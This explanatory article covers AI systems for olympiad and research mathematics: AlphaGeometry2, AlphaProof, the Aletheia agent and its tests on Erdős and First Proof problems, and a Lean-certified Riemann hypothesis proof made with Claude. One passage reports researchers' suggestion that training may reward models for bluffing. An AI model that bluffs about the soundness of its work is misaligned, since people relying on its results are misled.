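### Did later systems keep to data made from scratch?

AlphaGeometry2 kept the random diagrams but made them up to twice as large. Its training set has around 300 million theorems, and half of the proofs contain auxiliary constructions, up from 9%. The old way of removing unnecessary points was too slow for larger diagrams, because 20 candidate points give over a million combinations to test. The new version tries removing one point at a time, which takes about 20 checks. The team also added theorems about moving points, such as a point that always stays on a fixed circle. The generator finds these theorems using 17 patterns that people wrote.

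Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of the language models from scratch on the synthetic data. They also took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, already trained on public mathematics datasets, and trained it further on the synthetic geometry. The Gemini model was better at first at predicting geometric proofs, but a model of similar size trained from scratch caught up, and the two did equally well on the IMO problems. This is the best evidence for Trinh's claim, because human mathematics gave no lasting benefit to a single model once there was enough synthetic data. However, the two models suggested slightly different auxiliary points, and the full system used both kinds of model together, so AlphaGeometry2's top score didn't come purely from synthetic data.

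Zhu and colleagues kept the same procedure for GenesisGeo, including a check that removes unnecessary points, and added a picture of each diagram. But they started with an existing open language model instead of training one from scratch.

Zhao et al. (2026), in *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, departed furthest from the original method. Their system, InternGeometry, practises on synthetic problems that get harder as training goes on. It solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, two more than AlphaGeometry2, after training on 13,000 examples, or 0.004% of AlphaGeometry2's data. But that count excludes everything that InternGeometry's underlying model, the general-purpose InternThinker-32B, had already learned, including from human writing.

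## Did the approach carry beyond geometry, as Trinh hoped?

In the DeepMind post of January 2024, Trinh and Luong said their long-term goal was to build AI systems that can "generalize across mathematical fields". The researchers in Doan's article were bolder and hoped for help with the Millennium Prize Problems. Trinh and colleagues were more careful in the Nature paper, where they listed what anyone would have to build before the method could work in another field and left that to future work.

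By November 2026 AI had done what both hopes asked for, but mostly by a different method from the one in the paper.

### What another field would need

Proofs in other fields also need objects that appear nowhere in the problem, and Trinh and colleagues regarded auxiliary points as geometry's version of this general difficulty. They gave examples from four other fields and set a geometry proof line by line beside a proof of an inequality, Problem 2 of the 1964 IMO. The problem says that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

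a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

A standard solution introduces three new numbers x, y and z, with a = y + z, b = z + x and c = x + y. All three are positive because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so that, for example, 2x = b + c − a > 0. Substituting and expanding turns the inequality into x(y − z)² + y(z − x)² + z(x − y)² ≥ 0, which is clearly true. The algebra is routine, and the new numbers play the same role as the midpoint D in the isosceles triangle.

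To learn such steps from synthetic data, Trinh and colleagues wrote, a system needs four ingredients:

1. code that represents the field's objects and definitions;
2. a sampler that produces random premises;
3. a symbolic engine that works with those objects;
4. a traceback procedure for the engine.

They expected the code and the sampler to be hard to build for combinatorics, because people had formalized little of it. Building the engines and traceback requires deep expertise in the chosen field.

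Geometry also has the advantage that a diagram with a fixed set of points allows only a limited number of statements of the form "these four points lie on a circle", so the engine eventually runs out of things to deduce. In arithmetic, an engine that derived everything it could would go on forever without reaching anything interesting. For example, if n is even, it could deduce that n + 2 is even, then n + 4, and so on.

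The idea did carry over to inequalities, the nearest field. Chervonyi and colleagues say two later projects on olympiad inequalities used this kind of framework "to great success". One of them, by Wei, Sun and Wang, borrowed the phrase "without human demonstrations" for its title. But AlphaGeometry2 still can't handle problems that ask for a proof of an inequality between lengths or angles. Its developers published several pages of rules that the engine would need, such as the rule that a triangle's longer side faces its larger angle, but left them out of the system.

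### AlphaGeometry2 keeps the engine

AlphaGeometry2, with Trinh as joint lead author, has the same division of labour as the original. It solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 (42 of 50 items), up from 54%. Gold medallists averaged 40.9, which again includes partial credit. The notation now covers 88% of the problems.

Much of the work went into the engine. The old one couldn't accept two names for the same point, which ruled out a common trick. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. The language model can add a new point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine then proves that X′ is also on line b, X and X′ must be the same point, so X is on the circle. The new engine allows this and is also far faster. A run through 25 IMO problems that it can't solve alone takes 3.4 seconds, compared with nearly 20 minutes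 for the old engine.

The engine now helps the model choose points, too. Before each suggestion, the model receives the facts the engine has deduced, the further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and whatever else appears true in the drawing. Even with this help, the model's single most likely suggestion solved only two of the 26 problems that need added points. Trying 32 varied suggestions solved nine, and most of the rest needed a longer search.

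At the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds by adding one point to the diagram. Joseph Myers, who had criticized the first system, gave the solution all seven marks. A year later, a version that used Gemini to translate the problem from ordinary English solved the 2025 geometry problem in 20 seconds. This partly fixes the weakness Trinh had conceded in the Lean forum, though automatic translation had worked for only 33 of 44 earlier problems.

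Chervonyi and colleagues also tested whether the model could prove IMO problems without the engine. They had it write whole proofs, with 32 attempts at each problem. To check each step, they gave its premises to a fresh copy of the engine that could use only the rule the step cited. The model couldn't produce a complete proof, but most of its steps were valid, and small models did about as well as large ones. The team took this as support for the idea that language models "can be self-sufficient", but added that tools "will stay essential" until models run faster and stop hallucinating.

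They were more sceptical about using a language model as the checker. They wrote that Olympiad geometry needs long chains of exact algebra, and that language models are "notoriously unreliable even for basic arithmetics". Trinh co-wrote that paper, which the team submitted in July 2025. That month, another Google DeepMind system reached gold-medal standard at the IMO with proofs in ordinary prose.

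### AlphaProof and the return of human problems

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built for Lean, came between those two designs. Trinh isn't a co-author of its paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a neural network that takes the current state of a Lean proof, meaning the known facts and the remaining goals, and proposes the next command. If Lean can carry out the command, the proof moves to a new state, and a search program selects which of the resulting branches to pursue.

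One command in their illustration defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This is the key step in the classic proof that there is always a prime larger than n. If p were n or less, it would divide n!. Since it also divides n! + 1, it would then have to divide 1, which no prime does. The number n! + 1 appears nowhere in the statement of the theorem, so it is an auxiliary construction in the sense Trinh and colleagues meant.

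AlphaProof gets the first of the four ingredients from Lean, which can express most mathematics. A Gemini-based model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, which took the place of randomly generated theorems. Many translations changed a problem's meaning, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the altered statement. The network had first trained on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text and about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then improved by trial and error, using Lean to check which attempts had worked.

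AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, including the hardest of the contest. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to four of six, a silver-medal score. The computation took days, though, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Hubert and colleagues left geometry out of their own IMO test set because Lean's library still had poor support for it.

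Combining a neural network with a symbolic program carried over to algebra and number theory, but the symbolic part does less there. Lean mostly checks what the network proposes, though some of its commands can finish routine algebra on their own. People also had to supply the problems and many of the early examples again, whereas AlphaGeometry had needed neither from them.

### Aletheia replaces the engine with a critic

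The system that reached gold in July 2025 was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Google's general-purpose model that explores several lines of thought in parallel. It solved five of the six problems. Seven months later, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduced Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Deep Think. Trinh is the paper's second author. The team contrast Aletheia, which works "end-to-end in natural language", with AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which use formal languages.

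Aletheia has three parts, a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser, which are all Gemini models given different instructions. The Generator writes a solution and the Verifier checks it for mistakes. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a loop in which a solution is final if the Verifier finds nothing wrong. If the Verifier finds small errors, the Reviser corrects them and the Verifier checks the new version. If it finds a critical flaw, the Generator starts again. The loop ends when a solution passes or the attempts run out. If they run out, Aletheia can report that it has failed.

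Feng and colleagues found that a model often catches its own mistakes when it reads the finished solution apart from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest this may be because training rewards a model for bluffing, or because a long train of thought makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is, but they don't know which explanation is right.

Aletheia scored 93% on thirty olympiad-style problems. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level exercises, but more than 82% of those answers were right. Access to Python, which does exact calculations, helped only a little. Training the model to search the web helped more, because it then invented fewer references, though it could still cite a real paper for a theorem that isn't in it.

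The team also ran plain Deep Think on 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight of them, with twice the computing power. This is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks, because the test left out any problems that Deep Think might have solved but Aletheia had not.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems and ten lemmas

In the largest test, in December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 questions by Paul Erdős that the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 possible solutions, and human graders could give a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant.

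Of those 13 solutions, five pointed to answers already in print and four repeated published arguments. The other four appeared to be new, though two of them settled only part of a question. The team's experts thought none of the four deserved its own paper, but one led to a more general theorem that several mathematicians worked out with Aletheia and Deep Think.

A checker like Lean would have caught the 137 flawed proofs that Aletheia's Verifier had accepted. It wouldn't necessarily have caught the other fifty failures, where Aletheia had proved something true that didn't answer the question. Lean can confirm only that a proof matches the statement it receives, even if that statement is wrong. Heather Macbeth found much the same problem in the translated olympiad problems of 2024.

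Aletheia did better on a question about eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. The mathematicians who had raised the question could calculate some of them but had no general formula. Aletheia found one without human help, using algebraic combinatorics, a field those mathematicians didn't know well. Feng then wrote the paper. The team rated the result as publishable research but claimed no "major advance" for any of Aletheia's work.

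In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues, again including Trinh, reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) that Aletheia solved six of the ten, by majority opinion of the experts they consulted, and gave no answer to the other four. An internal OpenAI model solved about five (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026), and Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI's solutions involved some human guidance.

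The score of six combines two versions of Aletheia. Both answered the same six questions, but one got four right and the other five, and the team used its own expertise to pick the better answer to each. On Problem 8 the experts agreed about the mathematics but split five to two over whether a sketchy step needed too much extra detail for the proof to count as publishable after minor revisions. A proof in Lean would have had to fill in that step.

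Nine acceptable answers out of twelve is still a great improvement on 13 out of 200. The questions were easier in one respect, since someone had already found an answer to each, and most were lemmas, small results used to prove larger ones. But the models had also improved.

The two papers Trinh co-authored describe their systems' originality quite differently. The AlphaGeometry2 team reported that geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of its solutions. Feng and colleagues wrote that Aletheia's successes seemed to come from clever technique or wide knowledge "rather than what mathematicians would consider to be genuine creativity". They also found Aletheia more prone to error than human experts. Perhaps the contrast only reflects the difference between school geometry, where one unusual point can solve a problem, and research.

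### The Riemann hypothesis

In the summer of 2026, formal checking became part of the most ambitious results. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions by its model Astra to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that all ten had Lean certificates. Later that month the number theorist Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, announced Hadamard matrices of twelve sizes for which none had been known. These are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, so a simple program can check them.

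On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. It is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line in the complex plane, apart from certain well-understood exceptions. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

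*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the unusual form of the announcement, a four-page note with roughly 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, which expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

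The hope in Doan's article came true in less than three years, and in nearly the form the researchers had described, with AI helping a person solve a Millennium problem. The AI was Claude, a general-purpose language model that learned from human writing, rather than a later version of AlphaGeometry, and Lean checked the argument. Trinh and Luong's wider goal of AI that works across mathematical fields has also fared well, but the four-ingredient recipe has contributed little to it outside geometry and inequalities. Like AlphaGeometry, the work on the Riemann proof paired a neural network that can suggest ideas with a program that follows strict rules.

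The proof falls short of AlphaGeometry in readability, which mattered to Trinh. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize.
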